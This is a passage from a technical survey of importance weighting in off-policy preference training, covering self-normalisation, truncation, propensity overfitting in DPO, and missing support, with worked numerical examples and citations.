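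The gains are much larger when the weights are more uneven. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) estimates how well a new ranking system would do from the logs of an old one. For lists of 14 items, self-normalisation cut one estimator's mean squared error from 314.8 to 10.6, although it raised the squared bias from 1.05 to 4.04. In simulated robot tasks, *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports that the error fell from 204 to 0.24 in one environment. The source probabilities there were estimated, and normalising cancels any error that multiplies all the weights equally.

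Normalising does not always help. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found settings where self-normalisation made little difference and others where it slightly increased the error. The variance formulas imply that, when the weights are very uneven and $I$ is positive, normalising lowers the variance if the average of $f$, weighted by the squared importance weights, exceeds about half of $I$. A loss that is close to zero on the heavily weighted pairs does not meet this condition.

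Because exact weights average 1, one can also subtract $\lambda(\bar w - 1)$ from the plain estimate instead of dividing by the sum, where $\bar w$ is the mean weight and $\lambda$ is a chosen constant. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) favours this kind of correction. In the three-response example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.88, which gives a variance of $0.30/n$, slightly below the self-normalised figure. The estimate is unbiased if $\lambda$ is fixed in advance.

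Self-normalisation also accounts correctly for a constant added to the loss. If every loss rises by $C$, the true average rises by $C$, and so does the self-normalised estimate, because its weights sum to 1. The plain estimate rises by $C\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the mean weight. This is a minor flaw when measuring a fixed model, but training can change $\bar w$.

### Over the dataset, a minibatch or a prompt

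The sum in the denominator can run over different sets of pairs. Normalising over the whole dataset gives the smallest bias, but the weights depend on the model being trained, so every update changes all of them. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) describe the resulting memory demand as an obstacle to using the method with neural networks.

Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, prove that no function of a subsample gives an unbiased gradient of the self-normalised loss over the full dataset, so gradients computed from a few pairs at a time are biased. Replacing one record in the dataset changes the true gradient by an amount that depends on the old and new records and also, through the denominator, on all the others. If single records gave unbiased estimates, the true gradient would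 be the average of those estimates, and the change would depend only on the old and new records.

Normalising within each minibatch therefore gives a bias that depends on the batch size rather than the dataset size. In a batch of one pair, the normalised weight is always 1, so the weights correct nothing and the bias in the example is the full −0.18. It is −0.15 with two pairs and about −0.004 with 64, and averaging over more batches doesn't reduce it. Under the lognormal model for 400-token responses, the heaviest of 64 pairs typically has about half the batch's total weight. Deligiannidis and colleagues review work on biased gradients and report that such bias can leave a permanent error, slow convergence or do no noticeable harm, depending on its size.

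Minibatch normalisation also keeps the size of the updates steady. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) divides its weights by their batch mean for this reason. It gives larger weights to outputs likely to be the best of several attempts, so without the division, a batch of poor outputs could stall training. The drawback with importance weights is that a batch with no pairs typical of the target produces as large an update as a batch full of them.

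The third choice is to normalise over the responses to each prompt. Exact weights average 1 for each prompt, so this is also consistent, but only as the number of responses per prompt grows. It gives every prompt the same total weight and makes the loss insensitive to constant factors in the weights that differ between prompts. With a single pair per prompt, every weight becomes 1, so the reweighting has no effect.

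### Truncating before or after normalising

The order of capping and dividing the weights matters most in small batches. The table uses a cap of 2 and divides by the mean weight, which is the same as dividing by the sum except that the weights average 1 instead of summing to 1.

| Exact weights in the batch | Truncate, then normalise | Normalise, then truncate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 2.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 2 |
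| 1, 1, 3, 11 | 0.67, 0.67, 1.33, 1.33 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 2 |

Truncating first applies the cap to the probability ratio. This leaves the first batch unchanged and gives the second batch's third and fourth weights the same value. Normalising first makes the cap relative to the other pairs in the batch, so the second batch's third weight stays three times its first. Normalising first also works when the weights are known only up to a constant factor, as does capping at $\sqrt n$ times the average weight.

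However, if the weights are truncated after the division, they no longer average 1. They average 0.9 in the first batch and 0.81 in the second, so the estimate again depends on constants added to the loss. Dividing a second time fixes this but weakens the cap's limit on any one pair's weight. In the first batch, the largest weight is then 56% of the total, compared with 60% with no cap.

In a large dataset with exact weights, the mean weight is already close to 1, so truncating before or after normalizing caps nearly the same pairs. The two orders then differ only in whether the final weights average 1.

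### Propensity overfitting

In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) proposed self-normalisation to remedy a training failure they call propensity overfitting, where the propensity is the probability the source policy gave to a recorded output. A learner that minimises a weighted loss can change the weights as well as the losses. It can therefore lower the total by making all the recorded outputs less likely if the losses are positive, or more likely if they are negative, whether the outputs were good or bad.

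In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 1 to $k$, and the source policy chooses outputs at random. The loss is −2 if the output equals the input and −1 otherwise, so the best policy has an average loss of −2. If no input occurs twice, a policy that reproduces the recorded output for every recorded input has a weight of $k$ on every record, and its estimated loss is $-k$ or lower. With $k=100$, this policy appears at least fifty times better than the best one. Adding 2 to every loss makes each loss 0 or 1. A policy that avoids every recorded output then has weights of zero, so its estimated loss is zero, the same as the best policy's.

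Truncation offers no protection when losses are positive, because a cap does not stop weights from falling. Swaminathan and Joachims compared two training methods, both with capped weights and a variance penalty. On TMC, a dataset with 22 possible labels per item, the method without normalisation drove the mean uncapped weight to 0.000 when losses were positive. It got about 17 labels wrong per item, compared with 3.4 for the source policy. When the losses were shifted below zero, the same method had a mean weight of 2.8 and got 2.2 labels wrong per item. The self-normalised method had a mean weight of 0.94 and got 2.1 labels wrong per item in both cases.

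Self-normalisation works here because lowering all the weights together leaves the estimate unchanged, but the learner can still shift weight between records. Lawrence and colleagues show that a policy reaches the best possible self-normalised score if it gives some probability to one of the highest-scoring outputs in the log and none to any output with a lower score. Nothing controls where the freed probability goes, so it may go to outputs worse than the ones it left. They suggest stopping training early or adding a model to predict scores for outputs outside the log. The variance penalty also seems to matter. Without it, the self-normalised method of Swaminathan and Joachims got 3.6 labels wrong on TMC, slightly more than the source policy.

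The correction also depends on the exact weights averaging 1 for any policy the learner chooses. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a case where they don't, because the new policy can choose actions outside the source's range. Dividing by the mean weight then rewards a policy for shifting probability to actions that aren't in the data. Truncated weights average $1-R$, where $R$ is the average weight removed by truncation, and $R$ changes as the model trains. A weighted average of losses still stays within the range of those losses, but it may no longer reflect the loss on the model's own responses.

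Joachims and colleagues found a way to minimise the self-normalised loss using small batches. For a fixed mean weight, minimising this loss is equivalent to subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from every loss and minimising the plain weighted loss. They trained an image classifier with each of nine values of $\lambda$ and kept the one with the lowest self-normalised loss. The source policy had an error rate of 49%, and the trained network reached between 13% and 8.2%, depending on the amount of data. The network trained with $\lambda=0$, the plain weighted loss, did worse than the source policy.

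### Gradients through the weights in DPO

The DPO loss is always positive, and its pair weight $W$ contains the model in training. Write $\ell$ for the loss of one pair. The product rule gives

$$\nabla(W\ell) = W\,\nabla \ell + W\,\ell\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO gradient, and a descent step along it raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The second term comes from differentiating the weight. Since $\ell$ is positive, a descent step along this term lowers the probability of both responses.

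At the start of training, the model equals the reference model. If that model also generated the data, every weight is 1 and every loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The table shows how a descent step pushes each log-probability. In ordinary DPO, the push has size $\beta/2$, which is 0.025 for $\beta=0.05$, the value Nguyen and colleagues treat as standard for training on fixed data.

| Source of the push | Preferred response | Rejected response |
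|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Weight | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Total | −0.668 | −0.718 |

The preferred response's probability falls almost as fast as the rejected one's, and this doesn't correct itself as the model learns. The loss pushes the preferred response up with strength $\beta u/(1+u)$, while the weight pushes it down with strength $\log(1+u)$, where $u$ is positive and shrinks as the model ranks the pair better. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the downward push is larger for every $u$. Truncation doesn't prevent this either. It removes the downward push for pairs above the cap, because their weight is constant, but every pair starts with a weight of 1, which is below any cap greater than 1.

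With unlimited data sampled from the model, the initial downward pushes would cancel, because the probabilities of all responses cannot fall at once. With one pair per prompt, they do not cancel, so training moves probability from the two judged responses to unjudged ones. This is propensity overfitting in DPO. It may be one reason for the falling ratios that Nguyen and colleagues observed, if their code let gradients through the weights.

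Self-normalised weights change the second term. Let $\bar w_i = W_i/\sum_j W_j$ and let $L=\sum_i \bar w_i\ell_i$ be the weighted mean loss. Then

$$\nabla L = \sum_i \bar w_i\,\nabla\ell_i + \sum_i \bar w_i\,(\ell_i - L)\,\nabla\log W_i.$$

Dividing the weights by their sum subtracts the weighted mean loss from each loss in the extra term. At the start of training, all losses are 0.693, so every difference is zero and only the DPO gradient remains.

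The extra term returns once the losses differ. Suppose the mean loss has fallen to 0.60. A pair with a loss of 0.90 gets a downward push of 0.30 on both responses, ten times the push from the DPO loss, while a pair with a loss of 0.40 gets an upward push of 0.20 on both. The model therefore becomes less likely to write the responses it ranks wrongly, instead of learning to rank them correctly. This lowers the average loss over its own responses but teaches it little about what the judges prefer. It also leads toward the degenerate solution that Lawrence and colleagues describe, in which all the weight is on the easiest pairs.

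### Stopping the gradient

The other remedy is to treat the weights as constants when differentiating, as *WPO* does. The update is then a weighted average of ordinary DPO gradients, so the weights alone can no longer lower the probability of both responses. Self-normalisation still helps keep the scale of the updates steady.

The update no longer follows the gradient of the weighted loss, because it omits the term for how changing the model changes the pairs it would generate. As the importance weights change, the weighted loss can rise even when each update improves the ranking of the pairs it uses, which makes the loss curve harder to interpret. Standard guarantees for gradient descent on a fixed objective also don't apply directly. These drawbacks seem minor for preference learning, since the omitted term mostly rewards avoiding difficult pairs.

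In some cases, treating the weights as constants introduces no error. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) derives the full gradient of its objective, including the model's effect on the weights, and finds that the weights appear only as multipliers. Holding them fixed then gives the exact gradient, as a comparison with brute-force enumeration confirmed. Nguyen and colleagues also keep the weights outside the gradient in their proof that importance weighting restores DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, where differentiating the weights would add an unwanted term. When a separate reward model is trained, the importance weights are already constant, because they depend on the language model and not on the parameters being fitted.

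### Proportions that normalisation cannot restore

Dividing by the sum multiplies every weight by the same number, so it cannot restore the ratios that a cap changed. In the three-response example, the target would produce the pair B, C 30% of the time and the pair C, C 25% of the time. A cap of 2 followed by normalisation gives them 31% and 10%. Normalisation spreads the weight taken from C, C over all the other pairs in proportion to what each had left after the cap, including pairs such as A, A that the target rarely produces. Rescaling therefore brought the average loss back to 0.68 rather than 0.72.

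The distortion is larger for longer responses. In the lognormal model, truncating the weights at $e$ and then normalising them gives the pairs above the cap 30% of the weight instead of 50% at 100 tokens per response, and 42% instead of 86% at 400 tokens.

Normalising within groups can restore each group's total weight. In the equal mix of 100-token and 400-token pairs, normalising each length separately would bring the short pairs' share back from 74% to 50%. But within each group, the pairs most typical of the target would still have too little weight.

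## When does truncation change which behaviours are reinforced?

Truncated weights, once rescaled, give an exact average over a distribution that differs from both the source and the target. Training with them reinforces the behaviours that judges prefer on average under that distribution, which are sometimes the opposite of those judges prefer in the responses the model now writes.

### The implied target

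Multiplying the source probability of a response by its truncated weight gives

$$\mu(y\mid x)\,\min\big(w(y),\,c\big) = \min\big(\pi(y\mid x),\;c\,\mu(y\mid x)\big).$$

Dividing the right-hand side by its total, which is 1 minus the removed weight $R$, gives a probability distribution called the implied target. Responses with weights below the cap keep the same probabilities relative to one another as in the original target. Any response that the current model generates more than $c$ times as often as the source did is capped, before the division, at $c$ times its source probability.

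In the three-response example, a cap of 2 reduces only C's probability, from 50% to 40%, which is twice its source probability. After rescaling, the implied target is 22% A, 33% B and 44% C. B rises above the 30% it has under both the source and the original target because rescaling gives it part of the probability C lost.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) describe a system in which many copies of an agent collect experience for a central learner. The copies lag a few updates behind the learner, so its value estimates need importance weights, which the system truncates. If the learner can represent any value function, these estimates converge to the values of the policy proportional to $\min(\pi, c\mu)$, not the target policy. A second cap, on the weights that carry information back from later steps, affects only how fast the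 estimates converge.

He, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies*, discuss another compromise, a mixture that follows the target with probability $\alpha$ and the source otherwise. Its exact weight is $1-\alpha+\alpha w$. A mixture would leave B at 30%, but its weights are bounded only if the target's weights are.

With preference pairs, the cap usually applies to the product of two weights, so the implied target is a distribution over pairs, and there may be no model that would generate it. In the three-response example, a cap of 2 on the pair weight makes 12% of the pairs B, B and 10% C, C. A model that wrote its two responses independently and matched those percentages would produce the pair B, C about 22% of the time, but that pair makes up 31% of the implied target.

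Truncation also changes the mix of prompts. Exact weights average 1 for every prompt, so each prompt keeps its share of the total. If a cap removes 10% of the weight for one prompt and 60% for another equally common prompt, the first has 69% of their remaining weight. Prompts on which the model has changed most therefore count least, unless the weights are normalised separately for each prompt.

### A reversal in a model with one hedging parameter

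Suppose a model answers medical questions either by guessing at the cause (group A) or by giving instructions (group B). Each preference pair compares two answers from the same group, one of which hedges more. The judges always prefer more hedging in group A and less in group B. A single parameter raises or lowers the model's hedging in both groups.

Another model generated the dataset, and 90% of its pairs are from group A and 10% from group B. The current model would produce 40% from A and 60% from B. The exact pair weights are therefore $0.4/0.9 = 0.44$ for A and $0.6/0.1 = 6$ for B.

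For a linear model, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that a DPO step moves the parameters along the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The size of the step depends on how well the model already ranks the pair, and at the start of training it is the same for all pairs whose features differ by the same amount. So in the first update, each pair in A pushes hedging up, and each pair in B pushes it down, by one unit times the pair's weight. The table shows the average push per pair, leaving out a constant factor and treating the weights as constants.

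| Cap | Push up from A | Push down from B | Net push on hedging | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 | 90% |

With exact weights, the first update reduces hedging, which is what the judges want for most of the current model's answers. With a cap of 2, it increases hedging. The direction changes at a cap of 4, and rescaling the weights cannot change it back, because dividing the update by a positive number does not change its sign. The ESS rises from 26% to 62% as the direction becomes wrong, so it cannot be used to detect the error.

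Other treatments have the same problem in this example. With two groups, the ESS depends only on how the total weight is split between them, and it is at most 36% whenever B has half the weight or more. Any treatment that raises the ESS above 36% therefore leaves B with less than half the weight, which reverses the update. Flattening reverses it with any power below about 0.84, and a mixture reverses it when $\alpha$ is below 0.8.

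Further training doesn't undo the reversal. If the weights stay fixed and training continues until the loss stops falling, the model's predicted chance that judges prefer the more hedged answer equals A's share of the total weight, which is 40% with exact weights and 67% with a cap of 2. The average loss over the pairs the current model would produce is 0.67 with exact weights and 0.82 with the cap. The loss with the cap is higher than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing, but lower than the 1.42 from unweighted training.

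The amount of truncation needed to reverse an update depends on how evenly the judges' preferences are split. If $g$ is the push from one pair, the exact average push is $\bar g=\mathbb{E}_\mu[Wg]$, and by the earlier bias formula truncation shifts it by $-\mathbb{E}_\mu[(W-c)_+\,g]$. If no single push is larger than 1, this shift is at most $R$, the fraction of the weight removed, so truncation cannot reverse the update when $R$ is less than $|\bar g|$. In the hedging example, $|\bar g|$ is 0.2 and a cap of 4 removes exactly 20% of the weight, so this condition just fails. Had the judges wanted less hedging in 95% of the current model's pairs, $|\bar g|$ would be 0.9, and no cap that removed less than 90% of the weight could reverse the update. For the 400-token responses in the lognormal model, a cap of $e$ removes 75% of the weight, so truncation could reverse even quite a strong preference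 if the pairs favouring it have the large weights.

### When any positive weights will do

The model above has to compromise because it has only one hedging parameter. With separate parameters for A and B, it could satisfy the judges in both groups, and no choice of positive weights would change the result of training.

Shimodaira's argument about misspecified models explains why. With unlimited data, the weighted preference loss is a sum over pairs, and each term has the form

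$$W\mu(y_1)\mu(y_2)\,\big[-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\big],$$

where $p$ is the true probability that judges prefer $y_1$ and $q$ is the model's prediction. The term is smallest when $q=p$, whatever positive number stands in front. A model that can make every prediction correct at once reaches the minimum of the whole sum, whether the weights are exact, truncated or all equal. A model that can't do this must accept errors somewhere, and the weights then decide where. Masking is different because it sets some weights to zero, which leaves the model free to predict anything for those pairs.

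Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight-line fits to very flexible curves. Their error bound for arbitrary weights is made up of a part that shrinks as data accumulate and a part that does not. The second part is the distance between the best fit for the real target and the best fit for the distribution the weights imply. If the model can match the truth, this distance is zero, and they recommend weights that keep the variance low. They use squared error but extend the results to classification with two labels, which is closer to preference data.

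*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO itself can go wrong in this way, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the starting model writes each a third of the time. The model has one parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely, or the reverse. If most pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. If most pairs compare the first with the second, DPO makes the second more likely.

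Their example also shows how tight a cap must be to reverse the update. The loss implies that DPO moves in the wrong direction once pairs of the first and third responses have more than 65% of the total weight, if the other two kinds of pair are equally common. Suppose a source writes the best response once in 21 times and splits the rest equally between the other two. Pairs of those two then make up 83% of the comparisons between different responses, and unweighted DPO fails. Exact weights reduce their share to a third of the total weight. A cap of 2 leaves it at 55%, so the update is still in the right direction, and only a cap below about 1.34 reverses it. The hedging example is more fragile because the judges' preferences there are nearly balanced.

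Even a large language model with billions of parameters has to compromise when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. That model gives each response a single reward, and no set of rewards can describe judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With equal weights on the three comparisons, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If truncation reduces the weight of the comparison between C and A, then A comes first and C last. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses DPO without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. It finds that DPO makes responses more likely if they are more common among the chosen than among the rejected, so the makeup of the data can lead it to a very different policy from the one reinforcement learning would reach.

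### Training that stops early

A model that could eventually fit both groups' preferences may still be getting worse for one of them when training stops. Suppose A and B have separate hedging parameters but share other parts of the network, so that a change in hedging in one group causes a fraction $\rho$ of that change in the other. If the groups have total weights $a$ and $b$, the first DPO step improves the ranking in A in proportion to $a-\rho b$ and the ranking in B in proportion to $b-\rho a$.

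With exact weights, $b=0.6$ and $a=0.4$, so B always improves. A cap of 2 reduces $b$ to 0.2, and B then gets worse if $\rho$ is above 0.5. As long as $\rho$ is below 1, later updates can reverse this, because the gradients from A's pairs shrink as the model becomes confident about A. If nothing is shared, truncation only slows learning, and B's parameter needs three times as many steps to reach the same value.

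Experiments with neural networks also suggest that weights matter most early in training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained an image classifier to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights changed the predictions at first, but had almost no effect after 1,000 passes over the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, about the same as the 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

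Byrd and Lipton's explanation starts from linear classifiers. Once a classifier separates the two classes perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. The boundary it approaches depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed the theory for deep networks, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found in a small replication that the weights' influence faded in the same way. Penalising large parameters restored some of that influence in Byrd and Lipton's tests.

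This is only partly reassuring for preference training. DPO and reward-model training usually make only a few passes over the data, and weights, and therefore caps, have the most influence during those early passes. Even when the weights no longer matter, models trained with different weights may agree with each other and still be wrong about responses that are rare in the data.

### Capping pairs and capping responses

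The reversal in the hedging example comes from the balance between pairs. It cannot happen within one. If the weight of a pair is held constant, the gradient of its weighted DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,W\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big],$$

where $m$ is the model's current margin in favour of the winner. The cap changes $W$, which is positive before and after, so the pair still teaches the model to prefer the winner, only less strongly. The cap that Nguyen and colleagues propose for DPO is of this kind, because it applies to the product of the two response weights.

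Capping each response weight before multiplying has the same property, though it affects different pairs. With a cap of 2, response weights of 8 and 0.2 give a pair weight of 1.6, which a pair-level cap doesn't change but separate caps reduce to 0.4. If both response weights are 1.9, separate caps change nothing, but a pair-level cap reduces the pair weight from 3.61 to 2.

Some methods give each response its own weighted term in the gradient instead of multiplying the two weights together. In these methods, truncation can change the balance within a pair. Suppose the winner has a weight of 6 and the loser 1.5. Before truncation, the push towards the winner is four times as strong as the push away from the loser. With a cap of 2, it is only a third stronger. This changes the push on any feature the two responses share, such as a closing disclaimer. In a linear model, DPO neither reinforces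 nor discourages the disclaimer, because the shared feature cancels. With separate terms, the disclaimer gets a net push of +4.5 before truncation and +0.5 after. If the feature is equally strong in both responses, applying the same cap to both can shrink this push to zero but can't reverse it.

Using different caps for good and bad responses can reverse whether a behaviour is reinforced or discouraged. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) introduces TOPR, a reinforcement learning method that uses no importance weights for responses with positive rewards and truncates the weights of responses with negative rewards at 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as asymmetric clipping of whole responses. If $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\mu$ is the source of the responses, good responses count in proportion to $\mu$ and bad ones in proportion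 to $\min(\pi,\mu)$, so no single distribution of responses describes both.

TOPR is meant to let the model learn quickly from good responses it would rarely write, without training much on bad responses it has already stopped writing. If a good response and a bad one both have a weight of 0.01, exact weighting pushes their shared features up and down by the same tiny amount. TOPR pushes them up by 1 and down by 0.01. It will therefore also reinforce shared features that have nothing to do with why one response was better, at least until other data counteract this.

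### Long responses and rare styles

A cap of $c$ can only affect a behaviour that has become more than $c$ times as common as it was in the source. With a cap of 2, a style that makes up more than half of the source's responses can never be affected, because its share cannot more than double. A style that makes up 1% of the source's responses is affected once the target model uses it more than 2% of the time. If the target model uses it in half of its responses, and no other weights reach the cap, truncation and rescaling reduce its share of the total weight from 50% to 3.8%.

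Truncation is therefore least helpful for flaws that appear during training. If a model starts flattering users often, which the source policy rarely did, the few pairs in which judges rejected flattery are the best evidence against it. With exact weights, the total weight of these pairs rises as flattery becomes more common, but a cap of $c$ stops the rise once flattery is $c$ times as common as it was under the source policy.

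Length has a similar effect, since long responses typical of the target are the most likely to have weights above a fixed cap. If the current model hedges by adding qualifications, its answers will be longer, and truncation can weaken the evidence about hedging just because of that length.

Even exact weights can favour short behaviours when samples are finite. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, compares two policies on a task that lasts either 2 or 80 steps. One policy did well on the short version and the other on the long one. Running the policies directly gave median values of 1.39 and 39.52 respectively. Importance weighting with data from a policy that acted at random gave 0.98 and 0.010, so the much better policy looked about a hundred times worse. The long runs that would have shown its advantage had enormous weights, but practically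 none of them occurred in the data, so a cap on the weights could hardly have made the comparison worse.

Masking makes the dependence on length more direct. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) discard a whole response if the two policies differ too much at any one token. If each token independently has a probability $p$ of failing this test, a response of $T$ tokens is kept with probability $(1-p)^T$. With $p=0.001$, this probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 2% for 4,000. Li and colleagues are concerned about this for reasoning tasks, where correct solutions often need more steps. They propose a variant that tests an average over the tokens, which makes the chance of keeping a response roughly the same at all lengths but gives a weaker guarantee.

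### When a capped update is the better guide

An unbiased estimate can still favour the worse of two policies in most samples. In an example from Doroudi and colleagues, one policy takes an action worth 0.1 in 90% of cases and an action worth 1 in the rest, while another always takes the better action. From a single sample of the first policy, importance weighting picks the worse policy 90% of the time, because the sampled action is usually the one that the second policy never takes. For any fixed number of samples, the same problem occurs if the first policy takes the better action rarely enough. Doroudi and colleagues also prove that such comparisons can be trusted if the largest possible weight is small relative to the square root of the sample size.

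Suppose now that group B in the hedging example makes up 0.1% of the dataset and 10% of the current model's output, so each of its pairs has a weight of 100. The correct update increases hedging, because the total weight is 0.9 in favour and 0.1 against. A batch of 100 pairs has about a 10% chance of including at least one pair from B, and a single such pair outweighs the other 99 together. Exact weights therefore push the update in the wrong direction in about one batch in ten. With a cap of 2, reversing the update would take 32 pairs from B in the batch, which practically never happens.

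In the original example, truncation doesn't have this advantage. Exact weights give an update in the wrong direction in 12% of batches of 100 pairs, and weights capped at 2 do so in more than 99%. The two cases differ in whether the capped pairs would have changed the update's direction at full weight. If those pairs mostly agree with the rest of the data, or are too few to outweigh it even at full weight, truncation removes noise and keeps the direction. Over many small updates, the errors from exact weighting tend to cancel, but those from truncation add up.

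Research on language models often accepts some bias to reduce variance. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise write after receiving feedback. It drops the importance weights on the grounds that mild bias does less harm than the variance of weights that compound over many tokens. But *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that the bias from dropping the weights is zero when the policy being trained equals the one that generated the data, and grows as they move apart. These policies are often further apart for preference data than in reinforcement learning. The strength of the evidence also matters. In simulations with a misspecified regression model, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* found that unweighted fitting was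 competitive when the sample was small and the signal weak, and that stronger weighting did better as the signal became clearer.

Raising the cap as the amount of data grows avoids fixing the bias at one level. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that such a cap can bring the learning rate arbitrarily close to the best rate possible when there is no mismatch, even if the exact weights are unbounded. Their proof requires the higher moments of the weights to grow fairly slowly. Lognormal weights do not meet this condition, so the proof offers less assurance for long responses. In the first hedging example, Ionides's cap of $\sqrt n$ exceeds 4 once there are more than 16 pairs, and it leaves both weights unchanged from 36 pairs on.

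## What if the source of the responses is unknown or lacks some behaviours?

Raising the cap moves truncated weights closer to the exact ones, which only helps if the exact weights can be computed and would give the right answer. Computing them requires the source policy's probability for every response, which developers often don't have. For them to give the right answer, the dataset must contain the behaviours in question.

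### Behaviours that the data lack

Importance weighting multiplies what is in the dataset, so it cannot bring back a behaviour that isn't there. When the source can never write some of the target's responses, support is missing. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the weighted average of $f$ then has a bias of

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\,:\,\mu(y\mid x)=0}\pi(y\mid x)\,f(y)\Big].$$

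The estimate therefore counts $f$ as zero for every missing response. If $f$ is a loss, this amounts to assuming a perfect score on those responses.

Suppose the source in the three-response example never writes C, and writes A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Three quarters of the target's pairs contain a C. The weighted average loss over the source's pairs is then 0.13, compared with a true value of 0.72. Self-normalisation raises the estimate to 0.51 by treating the missing pairs as if they were like the rest. The pair B, C, the only one the reward model ranks wrongly, never appears in the source's data. The ESS for single responses rises from 61% to 82% of the sample because the largest weight is gone. The error arises even without a cap, so raising the cap doesn't reduce it.

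In theory a language model can write any response, because its softmax never gives a token zero probability, but many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, which makes other responses impossible. Even without this restriction, the data often lack rare behaviours. As *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) notes for correct answers, $N$ draws include something of probability $p_0$ with probability $1-(1-p_0)^N$, which is at most $Np_0$. A behaviour that the source shows once in a million responses has a 2% chance of appearing in 10,000 pairs. If the current model shows it in 10% of responses, its weight is 100,000. About 98% of such datasets omit the behaviour, and most of the others give it about 50 times too much weight. The estimate is unbiased only because these errors cancel over many datasets.

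Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of methods from fields as different as chemistry and climate science, separate these cases:

- If the target can produce sequences that the source cannot, no importance weight exists for them. The data then determine only a range for the target average.
- If the source can produce everything but the weights have no upper limit, the average can still be estimated, though perhaps slowly. Truncation belongs here.
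- If the two distributions share no sequences at all, or lie on different lower-dimensional sets, the weights are undefined and some other quantity has to take their place.

Chen and colleagues say that missing support is often mistaken for high variance. Truncation makes the numbers more stable, but the data still can't determine the answer. Chen and colleagues also state that one impossible step puts a problem in the third group, but they prove only that some target sequences are impossible under the source. The remaining sequences can still have valid weights, as A and B do above.

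When the quantity being estimated is bounded, a range can be useful. Suppose we want to know how often the target's responses beat a fixed model's, and the data cover 80% of what the target writes. If the covered responses contribute 0.5 to the win rate, the total lies between 0.5 and 0.7, because the other 20% can add at most 0.2. Narrowing the range requires an assumption, such as that judges treat similar responses similarly.

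The mean weight can help detect missing support. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, with correct source probabilities, its expected value is 1 minus the share of the target's responses that the source cannot produce, or 0.5 in the example without C. They therefore keep a learner away from unsupported actions by holding the mean weight near 1. This leads to the same constant shift of the loss that Joachims and colleagues used against propensity overfitting. The method did consistently well in tests on image classification and credit-card data. Filling the gaps with predicted rewards worked as long as the predictions were good, and banning unsupported actions did poorly.

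A mean weight below 1 is harder to interpret for long responses, because the sample mean also tends to fall below 1 when large weights are possible but rare. The guarantee for Sachdeva and colleagues' method depends on the square of the smallest source probability, which is far too small to be useful for whole responses. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports mean weights that deviate from 1 while training a language model, and attributes this to a mismatch between the learned and sampling policies. A mismatch alone would leave the expected mean at 1, so the cause must be missing support, wrong probabilities or too few samples.

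### A wrong denominator

Many datasets don't come from a single known model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose responses come from a pool of models. The pool includes proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to people training smaller models. The weights of Nguyen and colleagues use the probability under DPO's reference model instead, which is convenient but correct only if that model generated the responses.

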